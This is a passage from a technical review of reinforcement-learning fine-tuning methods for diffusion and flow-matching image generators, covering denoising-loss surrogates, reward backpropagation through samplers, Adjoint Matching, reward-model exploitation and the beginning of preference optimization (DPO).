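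*V-GRPO* (2026) cites DDPO as evidence that ELBO surrogates had underperformed on images. But the reward-weighted regression in DDPO is a weak test of these surrogates, because it has no likelihood ratio or clipping and its weights are never negative. Training on a poor image therefore still pushes the model towards producing it, though less strongly than training on a good one.

FPO uses negative advantages and clipping, but it also failed on images. Training was unstable when McAllister and colleagues used it to fine-tune a pretrained image model. They attributed the instability to the setting rather than the algorithm, because image models can deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own output. They also found the model sensitive to classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Training on self-generated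 data increased this sensitivity even without reinforcement learning.

*V-GRPO* instead attributes the instability to noise in the surrogate itself. The sizes of the denoising loss and its gradient vary greatly with the noise level. If each picture gets its own random times and noise, this variation can overwhelm the differences in reward. The experiments support this explanation at least partly. A plain ELBO version of GRPO was unstable on FLUX, which does not need classifier-free guidance during generation, so guidance cannot be the only cause.

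### Removing noise from the surrogate

The main remedy in *V-GRPO* is to draw one set of times and noise arrays for each prompt and use it for every picture in the group. This helps because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so any part of the gradient that all the pictures share cancels.

Suppose two pictures have advantages +1 and −1, and their loss gradients along some direction are 1 and 0.8 at one noise level and 10 and 8 at another. With shared draws, the weighted difference is either 0.2 or 2. With independent draws, it can also be 1 − 8 = −7 or 10 − 0.8 = 9.2. The average is 1.1 in both cases, but a single estimate from independent draws is nearly useless.

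*V-GRPO* also stratifies the times by dividing the schedule of noise levels into equal intervals and drawing one time from each, which prevents a set of draws from landing entirely at the noisy or the clean end. The last remedy is adaptive weighting. The method converts the velocity into a prediction of the clean image and divides the squared error by the average absolute error, so that gradients from different noise levels have roughly similar sizes. It treats the divisor as a constant during differentiation.

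Together these changes reduced the typical spread of the surrogate within a group, relative to its mean, from 17.0 to 3.8 per cent. On FLUX, removing either shared draws or stratification made training unstable again, while removing the adaptive weighting only slightly reduced the reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tolerated the loss of any one remedy, but not of all three. Training on FLUX did not converge with two draws per picture. Four were enough, and eight brought little further gain.

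Training remains somewhat unstable even with a cleaner surrogate, so *V-GRPO* also limits the size of the updates, using a method that depends on the task. Ratio clipping is usually enough. If each batch is used for only one update, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so *V-GRPO* smoothly limits extreme advantages instead. A KL penalty helps preserve earlier skills. When a model trained on GenEval was then trained on text rendering, its final GenEval score was 0.91 with the penalty and 0.87 with clipping.

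### Advantage weighted matching

The method of Xue, Ge and colleagues, advantage weighted matching (AWM), is simpler. It uses each batch once, so the upward bias in FPO's ratio never arises, and the update reduces to the gradient of

A ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − (x_1 − x_0)‖²

averaged over six draws of time and noise per picture. A positive advantage A pulls the velocity towards the one that leads to this picture, and a negative advantage pushes it away. A KL penalty, again a squared difference between velocities, keeps the model from moving too far.

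Their theory also gives a reason to prefer this loss to DDPO's step probabilities. They prove that maximizing the probability of a denoising step amounts to training the network on a noisy target, the slightly cleaner image from the next step, whereas ordinary training uses the finished image. Both targets are right on average, but the noisy one has a larger variance. At t = 0.5, their formula gives an extra variance per coordinate of 3.2 for a step of 0.1 and 8.1 for a step of 0.05. This increase is substantial, since the variance of the clean target there is at most 4 on average, and it grows as the steps get smaller. When Xue, Ge and colleagues trained small image models from scratch with noisy targets, the models learned in the right direction but more slowly.

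The proof assumes that successive images from the sampler have the same joint distribution as images from the forward process. This is exactly true only with an ideal network and infinitely small steps, and reinforcement learning does not specifically train the network to stay ideal.

AWM also departs from the bound that motivates it. The ELBO weights errors by (1 − t)/t, so an error at t = 0.1 counts 81 times as much as one at t = 0.9. Xue, Ge and colleagues found that a constant weight or a weight of t worked better. They used t in their main experiments, which makes an error at t = 0.1 count one ninth as much as one at t = 0.9. They attribute the improvement to the difference between likelihood and visual quality, which researchers had often observed. They also cite earlier work that found the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood relatively small. But AWM, FPO and *V-GRPO* don't measure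 this gap in the models they train, so the surrogate's success on images is evidence that the update raises reward, but not that the surrogate tracks the likelihood.

### DiffusionNFT: good and bad pictures without a likelihood

Zheng and colleagues avoid the question of the gap by dropping the likelihood. Their method, DiffusionNFT, turns each reward into a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means average for the prompt. It then treats r as the probability that the picture belongs to an imaginary set of good pictures, and 1 − r as the probability that it belongs to a set of bad ones. The two sets define a positive policy, which has a higher expected reward than the old model, and a negative policy, which has a lower one.

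Each policy has its own ideal velocity, v⁺ or v⁻. At any noisy image x_t, the old velocity is a weighted average of the two:

v_old = α v⁺ + (1 − α) v⁻

Here α is the probability that x_t came from a good picture. Rearranging shows that the way from the old model to the positive policy is also the way from the negative policy to the old model:

Δ = α (v⁺ − v_old) = (1 − α)(v_old − v⁻)

The vector Δ is the direction of improvement. DiffusionNFT finds it without training separate good and bad models. It builds both from the single network v_θ that it wants to improve:

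v_θ⁺ = (1 − β) v_old + β v_θ

v_θ⁻ = (1 + β) v_old − β v_θ

With u = x_1 − x_0 for the correct velocity, the loss is the average of

r ‖v_θ⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r) ‖v_θ⁻ − u‖²

Zheng and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the minimum is at

v_θ = v_old + (2/β) Δ

A case with a single number shows what β does. Let v_old = 0, and let the correct velocity be +1 for a picture with r = 1 and −1 for a picture with r = 0, each equally likely. Then v⁺ = 1, v⁻ = −1 and α = 1/2, so Δ = 1/2. The loss is

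½ (βv − 1)² + ½ (−βv + 1)² = (βv − 1)²

and its minimum is at v = 1/β, as the theorem predicts. With β = 1 the new velocity is 1, the same as that of the positive policy. With β = 0.5 it is 2, further than any example in the data. A smaller β therefore extrapolates beyond the good pictures. In their experiments it sped up learning at some cost in stability, and they used values of 1 and 0.1.

Zheng and colleagues also claim an advantage they call forward consistency. A velocity network has this property if its noisy images relate to its finished images exactly as they would under the forward process. Flow-GRPO optimizes the reverse steps without enforcing this relationship, while DiffusionNFT trains on images that the forward process has noised.

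The method still depends on varied samples. If all the pictures for a prompt earn the same reward, each has r = 0.5, Δ is zero, and the best velocity is the old one. Different draws of initial noise are enough to provide this variety, even with an ODE sampler, because the training signal comes from noising the finished pictures. ODE samplers gave better results than SDE samplers in DiffusionNFT, especially on a reward model that is sensitive to leftover noise. AWM reached similar rewards with either sampler. *Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented both methods alongside Flow-GRPO on FLUX, and the reward rose consistently with all three.

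Unlike a policy gradient, DiffusionNFT and the surrogate methods also require the generator to have a denoising-type training loss, meaning that its network must be able to predict a velocity, or something equivalent, from a noised copy of an output. A one-step generator trained another way may have no such loss.

### Several methods, one regression

Expanding the squares shows that DiffusionNFT and AWM are closer than their derivations suggest. Let d = v_θ − v_old be the change in the network's output, and h = u − v_old the old model's error. Apart from constants, the losses for one picture are

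DiffusionNFT, divided by β: β ‖d‖² − 2(2r − 1) d·h

AWM: A ‖d‖² − 2A d·h

Advantages average to zero, so the first term of the AWM loss roughly cancels over many pictures. The remaining term is linear in d and has no minimum, so the velocity would keep moving as long as training continued on the same batch. Adding a KL penalty of β‖d‖² towards the model that made the samples gives AWM the same form as DiffusionNFT, with 2r − 1 as the advantage. In the one-number example, both losses then have their minimum at 1/β.

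Li, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-Based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, carry this kind of unification further. They start from the problem of maximizing reward minus a penalty, of strength γ, for moving away from the old model. The solution multiplies the old probability of each picture by a weight that depends on its reward. With a KL penalty the weight is exponential in the reward, which leads to a method called FlowAWR. With another common measure of distance, the Pearson χ² divergence, the weight is linear:

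w = 1 + (R − mean reward)/γ

DiffusionNFT uses the linear weight without deriving it from a penalty. The derivation shows that the linear weight fails when it is negative, because a probability cannot be negative. Take a group with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5 the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. At γ = 0.2 they are −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 4.75, which do not describe any distribution. The exact solution subtracts a threshold from every reward, sets negative results to zero and divides by γ. At γ = 0.2 it gives weights of 0, 0, 0 and 4.

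With groups of 24 and DiffusionNFT's standard settings, the linear weights never become negative. Li, Zhao and Zhao show that the limit for those settings is a group of 26. When they made the updates five times as strong, weights became negative on 86.8 per cent of training steps and training collapsed. Either using the exact solution or subtracting a variance-minimizing baseline prevented the collapse. The baseline result suggests that negative weights are dangerous mainly when the updates are also large and noisy.

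In their other experiments, measuring the error on the predicted clean image rather than on the velocity made learning much faster. The error in the clean image is t times the error in the velocity, so this choice multiplies the squared velocity error by t² and emphasizes high noise levels. *V-GRPO* and AWM also did better with more weight on high noise levels. DiffusionNFT collapsed with a weight of 1 − t, which, like the ELBO's weight, favours low noise levels. The best-performing losses therefore differ from the likelihood bound, and it is probably more accurate to think of them as regressions towards better velocities.

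Li, Zhao and Zhao found that stratifying the times made training worse. This disagrees with *V-GRPO*, but the two groups appear to have stratified different things. *V-GRPO* divides up a discrete schedule of noise levels, whereas Li, Zhao and Zhao spread the draws evenly between 0 and 1. Their sampler never evaluated the network below t = 0.43, so 43 per cent of the evenly spread draws trained the network at times the sampler never used. They got the best results by noising each finished picture only to the levels the sampler had used. Training can use any sampler, but it still seems to benefit from matching its noise levels to that sampler's.

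In another experiment, the target always started from the original pretrained model, as in a method called RAM, instead of from a recent copy. Training stalled at a low reward unless the updates were very large, in which case it eventually collapsed.

### The gap between forward and reverse

In the DiffusionNFT experiments, the reward collapsed almost at once when Zheng and colleagues removed the negative term. This conflicts with the paper's theory, in which the positive and negative policies define the same direction Δ, so training on the good pictures alone should work. In the one-number example, the positive term by itself also has its minimum at 1/β.

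Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, trace the failure to an assumption about forward consistency. The theory supposes that the velocity the sampler uses is the ideal one for the pictures it generates. In practice, noising those pictures and averaging the correct velocities gives a slightly different answer. Call the difference e, and let q be the average r of the pictures that could have produced a given noisy image. Wan and colleagues show that, with the true reward direction written as g, the two terms push the velocity by

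positive term: g + q e

negative term: g − (1 − q) e

The sum is 2g + (2q − 1) e. Using both terms doubles the useful part, g, and cancels some of e, the part unrelated to reward. The cancellation is complete only where q = 0.5. At high noise, it is hard to tell from an image how good the finished picture will be, so q is close to 0.5. Later in the denoising process the outcome becomes clearer, and q can move away from 0.5. Where q = 0.9, for instance, 0.8e remains.

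The same analysis explains why DiffusionNFT needs a slowly changing model to generate its samples. Zheng and colleagues use a moving average of recent versions of the network, and training collapsed when they used the latest version instead. The moving average, v_old, lags behind v_θ, so the term β‖d‖² pulls the network back and opposes the leftover push. When Wan and colleagues kept the samples from the moving average but removed this pull, training still collapsed. The lag is hard to set because too short a lag risks collapse and too long a lag slows learning. Settings tuned for Stable Diffusion 3.5 made training unstable on FLUX.

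The DiffusionART method never uses the forward velocity. For each prompt, it computes the covariance between the rewards and the finished images and scales it to a standard size. With only two images, this is the direction from the one with the lower reward to the one with the higher reward. The method then trains the network to shift its velocity in the direction of the scaled covariance at every noisy image the sampler passed through. It updates the network twice on each batch with the same targets, so that the second update also pulls back any part of the network's output that the first moved too far.

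A single direction per prompt is a crude approximation. It is correct at the start of denoising, when the image is pure noise, but it doesn't account for faults that become visible in a partly finished image. DiffusionART gives more weight to the noisier images, where the approximation is better. In a video experiment, groups of two did about as well as groups of eight with pairwise feedback, and used less than a third of the computing time.

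DiffusionART keeps the ODE sampler but loses some of the forward process's convenience because it has to store the noisy images along each path. It also reuses Flow-GRPO's Gaussian steps to judge whether the network has moved too far. It calculates how different the old and new networks' steps would be if the sampler added noise, and blocks updates that would widen a difference that is already large. Without this safeguard, the reward in one video experiment fell sharply around training step 200 before recovering.

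## The case for differentiating the reward through the sampler

Policy gradients and the denoising-loss methods use the reward only as a number. But many reward models are neural networks, so a program can differentiate their output with respect to their input. For a reward model that scores pictures, the derivative gives the direction of pixel changes that raises the score fastest, so a developer does not need to try random variations to see which score higher. A deterministic sampler is then an advantage, because it makes the finished picture a differentiable function of the generative model's weights and the initial noise.

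### The pathwise gradient

Write x_0 = g_θ(x_1) for the picture that an ODE sampler makes from the initial noise x_1, so that g_θ contains all the sampler's steps. The expected reward is the average of R(g_θ(x_1)) over the noise. The distribution of the noise does not depend on θ, so the derivative can move inside the average, and the chain rule gives

∇J = E[ (∂x_0/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_x R(x_0) ]

This is the pathwise gradient. The factor ∇_x R is the derivative of the reward with respect to the picture, and ∂x_0/∂θ describes how the picture changes when the weights change. The formula contains no probability, and one picture per prompt is enough for an estimate because the estimate doesn't require comparing samples.

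In the earlier one-dimensional example, the action was a = m + s e and the reward was R = a + c. Since dR/da = 1 and da/dm = 1, every sample gives a pathwise estimate of exactly 1, the true gradient. This holds at any noise strength, including s = 0, where the score-function estimate does not exist. With a curved reward, the pathwise estimates vary. If R = −(a − 3)², each one is −2(m + s e − 3), with variance 4s². Reducing the noise therefore makes the pathwise estimate more precise, but generally makes the score-function estimate worse.

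The pathwise gradient also gives the correct answer of +1/2 in the uniform example, where the score-function formula gave −1/2. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ can be written as θu, with u uniform between 0 and 1. If the reward is the number itself, its derivative with respect to θ is u, which averages to 1/2.

Differentiating through the sampler requires a reward with a useful slope. Suppose the reward is 1 when a is positive and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the pathwise estimate is always zero. With m = 0 and s = 1, the true gradient is about 0.40, and the score-function estimator would estimate it correctly on average.

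### A reward model in place of a critic

The same idea has a longer history in robot control. Silver and colleagues proved the deterministic policy gradient theorem in 2014. Let μ_θ(s) be the single action that a policy takes in state s, and let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after taking action a there and following the policy from then on. The theorem states that

∇J = E[ ∇_θ μ_θ(s) ∇_a Q(s, a) ], evaluated at a = μ_θ(s)

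where the average runs over the states that the policy visits. Under mild conditions this is the limit of the ordinary policy gradient as the noise in the policy goes to zero. Nobody knows Q in advance, so algorithms based on the theorem train a second network, called a critic, to predict it from experience, and then differentiate the critic.

An image generator fits this scheme if the prompt and the initial noise are the state and the finished picture is the action. No further actions follow, so Q is the picture's reward, and a reward model trained on human judgements serves as the critic. An ordinary critic keeps learning from the policy's latest actions, but a reward model usually stays frozen, so its errors persist when the generator starts making pictures unlike those the reward model was trained on.

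The theorem does not make the derivative of the action easy to compute. Zhang and colleagues warn that sending a critic's gradient back through tens or hundreds of sampling steps amplifies the critic's errors and can make the gradient vanish or explode. Their method avoids differentiating the sampler by training a policy with a tractable likelihood, such as a Gaussian, to choose the sampler's initial noise, and separately retraining the sampler on the improved actions.

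### Shortening the chain

Differentiating a long sampler causes two problems. First, backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network, needs the intermediate results of every network evaluation, and a large model running for 50 steps produces more of them than memory can hold. Second, the derivative for an early step can become very large or very small, because every later step multiplies it by a matrix. If each of 50 steps stretched some direction by 10 per cent, the derivative would grow by a factor of 117, and if each shrank it by 10 per cent, about 0.5 per cent would be left.

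Three projects from 2023 dealt with this in similar ways.

| Method | Steps it differentiates | What the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | one, chosen at random near the end | a predicted clean image |
| DRaFT | all | the finished image |
| DRaFT-K | the last K | the finished image |
| AlignProp | a random number of the last steps | the finished image |

ReFL runs the sampler without recording derivatives until it reaches the chosen step, then predicts the clean image directly from that step. For a flow-matching model, the prediction is x_t − t v_θ(x_t, t). The step must be late because predicting from a very noisy image gives a blurred picture that the reward model cannot score accurately.

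*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* introduces DRaFT, which can differentiate through all 50 sampling steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by using two techniques to save memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. Gradient checkpointing stores only the noisy image at the start of each step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass, which uses less memory but more computation. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, also uses both techniques.

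Full backpropagation could make the gradients explode, and it learned less from the same number of training steps than DRaFT-K, which backpropagates through only the last K sampling steps. Differentiating only the last step gave the most reward per unit of compute. A variant called DRaFT-LV lowers the variance of the gradients by adding fresh noise to the finished image, repeating the last step and combining the resulting gradients. With two repeats, it learned about twice as fast as the one-step version and used roughly 10 per cent more compute.

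DRaFT was more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, a policy-gradient method, on a reward for aesthetic quality with 45 animal names as prompts. However, the early sampling steps fix the layout of the image, so training only the last few can change colours and textures but can hardly move a dog from the left of a cat to the right.

### Reaching the early steps

DRTune, from 2024, differentiates through a few steps from anywhere in the chain but treats the noisy image entering each step as a constant. This removes the long products of matrices, but it also discards part of the gradient.

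A sampler that updates a single number shows which part of the gradient is lost when the input to the velocity is treated as a constant at each step. Let the velocity be θx, with θ = 1, and start from x = 1. Two steps of size 0.5, each subtracting 0.5θx, take x to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The result is (1 − θ/2)², so its derivative with respect to θ is −0.5. With the inputs treated as constants, the first step contributes −0.5 and the second −0.25, for a total of −0.75. The missing +0.25 comes from the first step changing the input to the second step's velocity.

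Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, call this missing part the nested gradient and restore some of it. Their method generates a picture with all 25 steps and picks two noise levels at random, k and a lower one, j. It then covers the distance with two long steps:

x̂_j = x_k − (k − j) v_θ(x_k)

x̂_0 = x_j − j v_θ(x_j)

These leaps do not land exactly on the images the sampler produced. The program therefore uses the sampler's images as values and the leaps only for derivatives, so the reward model scores the image the sampler actually produced. Memory use does not grow with the length of the chain, and the method can train any step. It multiplies the nested gradient by 0.3 to keep it from dominating and gives less weight to pairs of leaps that land far from their targets.

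Liang and colleagues trained FLUX with HPS-v2.1 as the reward, which raised its average HPS-v2.1 score from 0.308 to 0.409, compared with 0.388 for DRTune. The score still reached 0.406 without the nested gradient, so most of the advantage over DRTune came from other parts of the design. They also trained FLUX on GenEval-style prompts with the same reward, using both their method and the policy-gradient method MixGRPO. The table gives GenEval accuracy in per cent.

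| | FLUX | MixGRPO | LeapAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.4 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| Relative position | 19.5 | 24.3 | 30.3 |
| Matching attributes to objects | 45.3 | 56.3 | 66.0 |
| Counting | 66.9 | 80.0 | 72.5 |

LeapAlign did better overall, and its lead on position fits the idea that training the early steps improves layout. MixGRPO was clearly better at counting.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, found a weakness in the leaps. When a leap lands far from the real picture, the program combines the reward's derivative at one picture with the sampler's derivative at another, and in their runs the reward sometimes collapsed when this error was large. Their alternative, FlowBP, stores the velocity from every step of an ordinary run. It then replays the run, recomputing only a few of the velocities with derivatives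 switched on. The replay ends at exactly the same picture, and in the simplest version the gradient is just a sum over the recomputed steps:

∂x_0/∂θ = −Σ h_i ∂v_θ(x_i)/∂θ

where h_i is the size of step i. A second version adds back a scaled nested gradient, and a third keeps the leaps but makes them more accurate by using several velocities for each. On FLUX the three versions reached HPS-v2.1 scores between 0.408 and 0.413, slightly above LeapAlign's 0.406 in the same tests.

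These tests also weaken the case for training early steps. When Wang and colleagues trained on general prompts rather than GenEval-style ones, DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, scored 68.3 per cent on GenEval. This was higher than LeapAlign's 67.4 per cent and not far below the 69.9 per cent of the best version of FlowBP. Training the early steps probably helps composition most when the training prompts are about composition.

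Li, Zhao and Zhao object that reward backpropagation, like a policy gradient, requires a long denoising trajectory and has high variance. The newer methods must still generate the whole trajectory, but they differentiate only a small part of it. Training runs can also be short. LeapAlign and FlowBP needed 300 updates on FLUX with a batch size of 64.

### Adjoint Matching and the noise it needs

All these methods raise the reward without specifying what the trained model should look like at the end. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, start from a definite target, the distribution

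p*(x) ∝ p_base(x) exp(R(x))

where p_base is the original model's distribution of pictures. This is the exponential weighting that a KL penalty leads to, and reinforcement learning for language models often has the same target. A picture that the original model would never make stays impossible. Multiplying R by a constant λ sets how strongly the reward counts.

To reach this target, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a problem in stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering a noisy process at the lowest cost. The control is a change to the sampler's motion at each step, and its cost is half its squared size. The total cost along a path, averaged over paths, equals the KL divergence between the new sampler's paths and the old one's if both start from the same initial noise.

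Training can change what happens after the initial noise but not how often each initial noise occurs. It therefore reweights the pictures separately for each starting point, which biases the result. Suppose two starting points, A and B, are equally likely. A leads to a good picture 25 per cent of the time and B 75 per cent, and the rest are dull. Let exp(R) be 4 for good pictures and 1 for dull ones. Half of all pictures are good before training, so the target distribution is 4/(4 + 1) = 80 per cent good. Reweighting separately gives 1/1.75 = 57 per cent for A and 3/3.25 = 92 per cent for B, which average to 75 per cent instead of 80.

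The bias is worst with an ODE sampler, where the starting noise fully determines the picture. Suppose two starting noises, A and B, are equally likely, and A always leads to a dull picture and B to a good one. Reweighting the paths from each starting noise changes nothing, so the share of good pictures stays at 50 per cent. Any change to a deterministic path would have an infinite KL divergence from the original.

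The bias disappears if the finished picture is independent of the initial noise. Both starting points then lead to good pictures half the time, and reweighting gives 80 per cent for each. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. It adds so much fresh noise in the early steps that nothing of the starting point survives. Several noise schedules achieve this in theory, but only one also preserves the relationship between velocity and score that an SDE sampler relies on. With noise at t = 1, it is

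σ_t = √( 2t / (1 − t) )

A model trained with this schedule produces the target distribution whatever noise the user later chooses, including none. The schedule is Flow-GRPO's formula with the noise level a set to √2 (about 1.41), which is in the range that ruined pictures in Flow-GRPO's 10-step training.

Training works backwards from the finished picture. The program computes the reward's gradient there and carries it back along the path using derivatives of the frozen original model, which gives a vector g_t at each noisy image. It then trains the network by ordinary regression towards the velocity

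v_base − (σ_t²/2) g_t

Adjoint Matching treats each step as a separate regression, so it doesn't have to backpropagate to the weights through the whole chain, and it computes no likelihood ratio. Although it uses the reward's gradient, it still needs noise to make the image independent of its starting point, not to compute a likelihood. This independence is needed for the KL penalty to lead to the right distribution.

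The experiments used a flow-matching image model and ImageReward as the reward. The table shows two scores that were not used as training rewards and a measure of how much the images for the same prompt differ. All three were measured after training, with the noise switched off.

| Method | HPS-v2 | Match to prompt (ClipScore) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.9 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
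| ReFL | 23.1 | 30.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT, last step only | 24.4 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 23.3 | 31.4 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 24.5 | 31.7 | 37.2 |

At the higher λ, Adjoint Matching scored as well as DRaFT on HPS-v2 and kept more of the original model's diversity, though it still lost about a third of it. Some loss is inevitable because the target distribution concentrates on fewer images as λ grows.

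Guo, Sheng and colleagues (*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, 2026) gave up the exact target to remove the noise. They use the ODE sampler and penalize the size of the change in velocity, a penalty that stays finite where a KL divergence would not. They also backpropagate the reward gradient through only the last few steps. With one step instead of all 20, each update on FLUX.2-Klein took 32 seconds instead of 345, and HPS-v2 rose to 0.413 instead of 0.382.

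Guo and colleagues also measured coverage, which shows how much of the original model's variety survives. Their one-step version with a squared penalty scored 0.376, compared with 0.080 for DRaFT and 0.047 for ReFL. This comparison slightly favors their method, because its HPS-v2 score was only 0.413, below ReFL's 0.466. A sixth-power penalty raised the HPS-v2 score to 0.470 and lowered coverage to 0.139, still about three times ReFL's. So at a similar reward, the method preserves more variety than ReFL, without needing the memoryless noise. The exact target seems to matter less in practice than having some penalty for moving away from the original model.

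Other recent methods train the velocity directly towards a reward gradient. Shin et al. (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, describe two that aim to preserve diversity. VGG-Flow matches the change in velocity to the gradient of a learned value function, which is close to a critic for unfinished pictures. ∇-GFlowNet builds reward gradients into a different training objective. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) simplifies this family by using the reward's gradient at the finished picture for earlier steps as well, without carrying it back through the chain.

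### Rewards that have no gradient

Differentiating the reward avoids the need for random actions and a tractable likelihood, but it excludes some of the most reliable rewards. GenEval's object detector counts giraffes in whole numbers, and a slight change to the pixels normally leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is normally zero. A text checker that counts wrong characters has the same problem. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) gives direct human feedback as the most notable case, since a person's verdict has no derivative.

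Developers can sometimes find a differentiable substitute for a reward that isn't differentiable. The DRaFT experiments included rewards for image compressibility and for adding or removing objects. Some researchers have backpropagated through a vision-language model that judges the image, which could in principle cover almost any question about it. Liang and colleagues suggest training a differentiable model to predict the reward but leave this to future work. McAllister and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from the difference between two similar images and the difference between their rewards.

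A substitute can fall well short of the real check. LeapAlign raised FLUX's counting accuracy from 67 to 73 per cent with a general preference model as its reward. Flow-GRPO, which could use the detector's count directly, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy from 50 to 95 per cent. The comparison is rough because the models and training lengths differ, but for counting, the right reward probably matters more than an efficient gradient.

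### Exploiting the reward model

A reward gradient also leads a generator efficiently towards the reward model's mistakes. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to produce a badly wrong output, and attackers usually find them by following the network's gradient. Reward backpropagation follows the same gradient, but changes the generator's weights rather than a single image. It can therefore push the generator towards a flaw that no sample has yet shown, whereas a policy gradient can only reinforce flaws that already appear in samples.

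In an early case from the DRaFT experiments, pictures of the 45 animals improved at first, but with further training the model collapsed to making nearly the same high-scoring picture every time.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists biases in reward models that generators learn to exploit. HPS-v2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images, and ImageReward to overexposed areas. Part of the problem is that the people who label the training data often disagree about pictures. Shen and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of 65.7 per cent for ImageReward's test set and 59.7 per cent for the data behind HPS-v2.

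They fine-tuned FLUX with several methods, all using HPS-v2.1 as the reward model, and asked trained annotators to rate pictures for 500 prompts. The table shows the share of pictures that the annotators rated excellent overall.

| Method | HPS-v2.1 | Rated excellent | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.289 | 5.3% | none |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 4.7% | 24 |
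| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 29.4% | 5.3 |

ReFL raised the measured reward the most, but its pictures got the worst ratings. DanceGRPO also raised its score while lowering quality, as it had in Xue and colleagues' own tests, and it used 30 times as much compute as ReFL.

The last two methods are by Shen and colleagues. Direct-Align makes the early steps trainable by adding known noise to a finished picture. The network removes a small part of this noise and the program subtracts the rest exactly, so the reward model receives a clear picture even when the noise level was high. Shen and colleagues expected this to reduce exploitation, which they blame partly on training only the late steps. Direct-Align alone did not reduce it, since its pictures still got worse ratings than the original model's.

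SRPO combines Direct-Align with a different reward. Models such as HPS-v2.1 turn the picture into one vector and the prompt into another, and the score depends on how well the two match. SRPO scores each picture twice, once with a desired word such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an undesired one, and trains on the difference:

R = f(x) · (C_1 − C_2)

Here f(x) is the vector for the picture, and C_1 and C_2 are the vectors for the two prompts. If a reddish tint adds the same amount to both scores, it cancels out. The share of excellent ratings rose more than fivefold, while the ordinary HPS-v2.1 score did not change. Realism was both the goal of training and one of the qualities the annotators judged, so the comparison favours SRPO over methods trained on the plain score. SRPO's GenEval score also fell slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665.

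Simpler precautions are common but weaker. Users of DRaFT and ReFL often stop training early, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found the results sensitive to the stopping point. With LoRA, a developer can scale down the added matrices after training to get a model between the original and the fine-tuned one. LeapAlign stops optimizing a picture's reward once it passes 0.55. The average HPS-v2.1 score after training was 0.409, so this limit probably affected few pictures.

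## The case for learning from preference pairs

People can usually say which of two pictures is better, even when they can't say whether one deserves a score of 0.6 or 0.7. In preference training, a person or a model chooses the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and the developer trains the generator to favour the winner. The choice doesn't have to be differentiable, whereas a reward does if the generator is trained by backpropagating through it. The developer can also collect every pair in advance, so the generator doesn't have to produce samples during training.

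Preference training therefore removes the need to explore during training, but it still requires a likelihood, or a substitute for one, because the loss contains the probability of each output.

### From choices to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a standard objective for language models, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The best distribution for this objective is

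p*(x) = p_ref(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z

This is the same exponential weighting that Adjoint Matching aims for. Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it is impractical because it sums over every possible output for the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

R(x) = β log( p*(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β log Z

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers the winner x_w to the loser x_l is logistic(R(x_w) − R(x_l)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. Putting the trained model p_θ in place of p* and maximizing the probability of the recorded choices gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

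loss = −log logistic(β M)

M = log( p_θ(x_w) / p_ref(x_w) ) − log( p_θ(x_l) / p_ref(x_l) )

Suppose β = 1 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. Then M = log 4, and the model implies an 80 per cent chance that a person prefers the winner, up from 50 per cent before training.

The gradient of the loss is

−β logistic(−β M) ( ∇log p_θ(x_w) − ∇log p_θ(x_l) )

The DPO gradient uses ∇log p_θ, as the score-function gradient does. But a policy gradient averages over the model's own samples, while DPO averages over a dataset that can come from anywhere. DPO gives each pair a weight that is largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model learns the ranking. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weight, language models could degenerate. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and it matched or improved on PPO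 in summarization and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Language models can compute log p_θ exactly, but for an image model it is the log-density of a finished picture, which takes too much computation to evaluate.

### Diffusion-DPO and its approximations

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models as Diffusion-DPO. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, gives a derivation that uses several approximations to replace the density with denoising errors.

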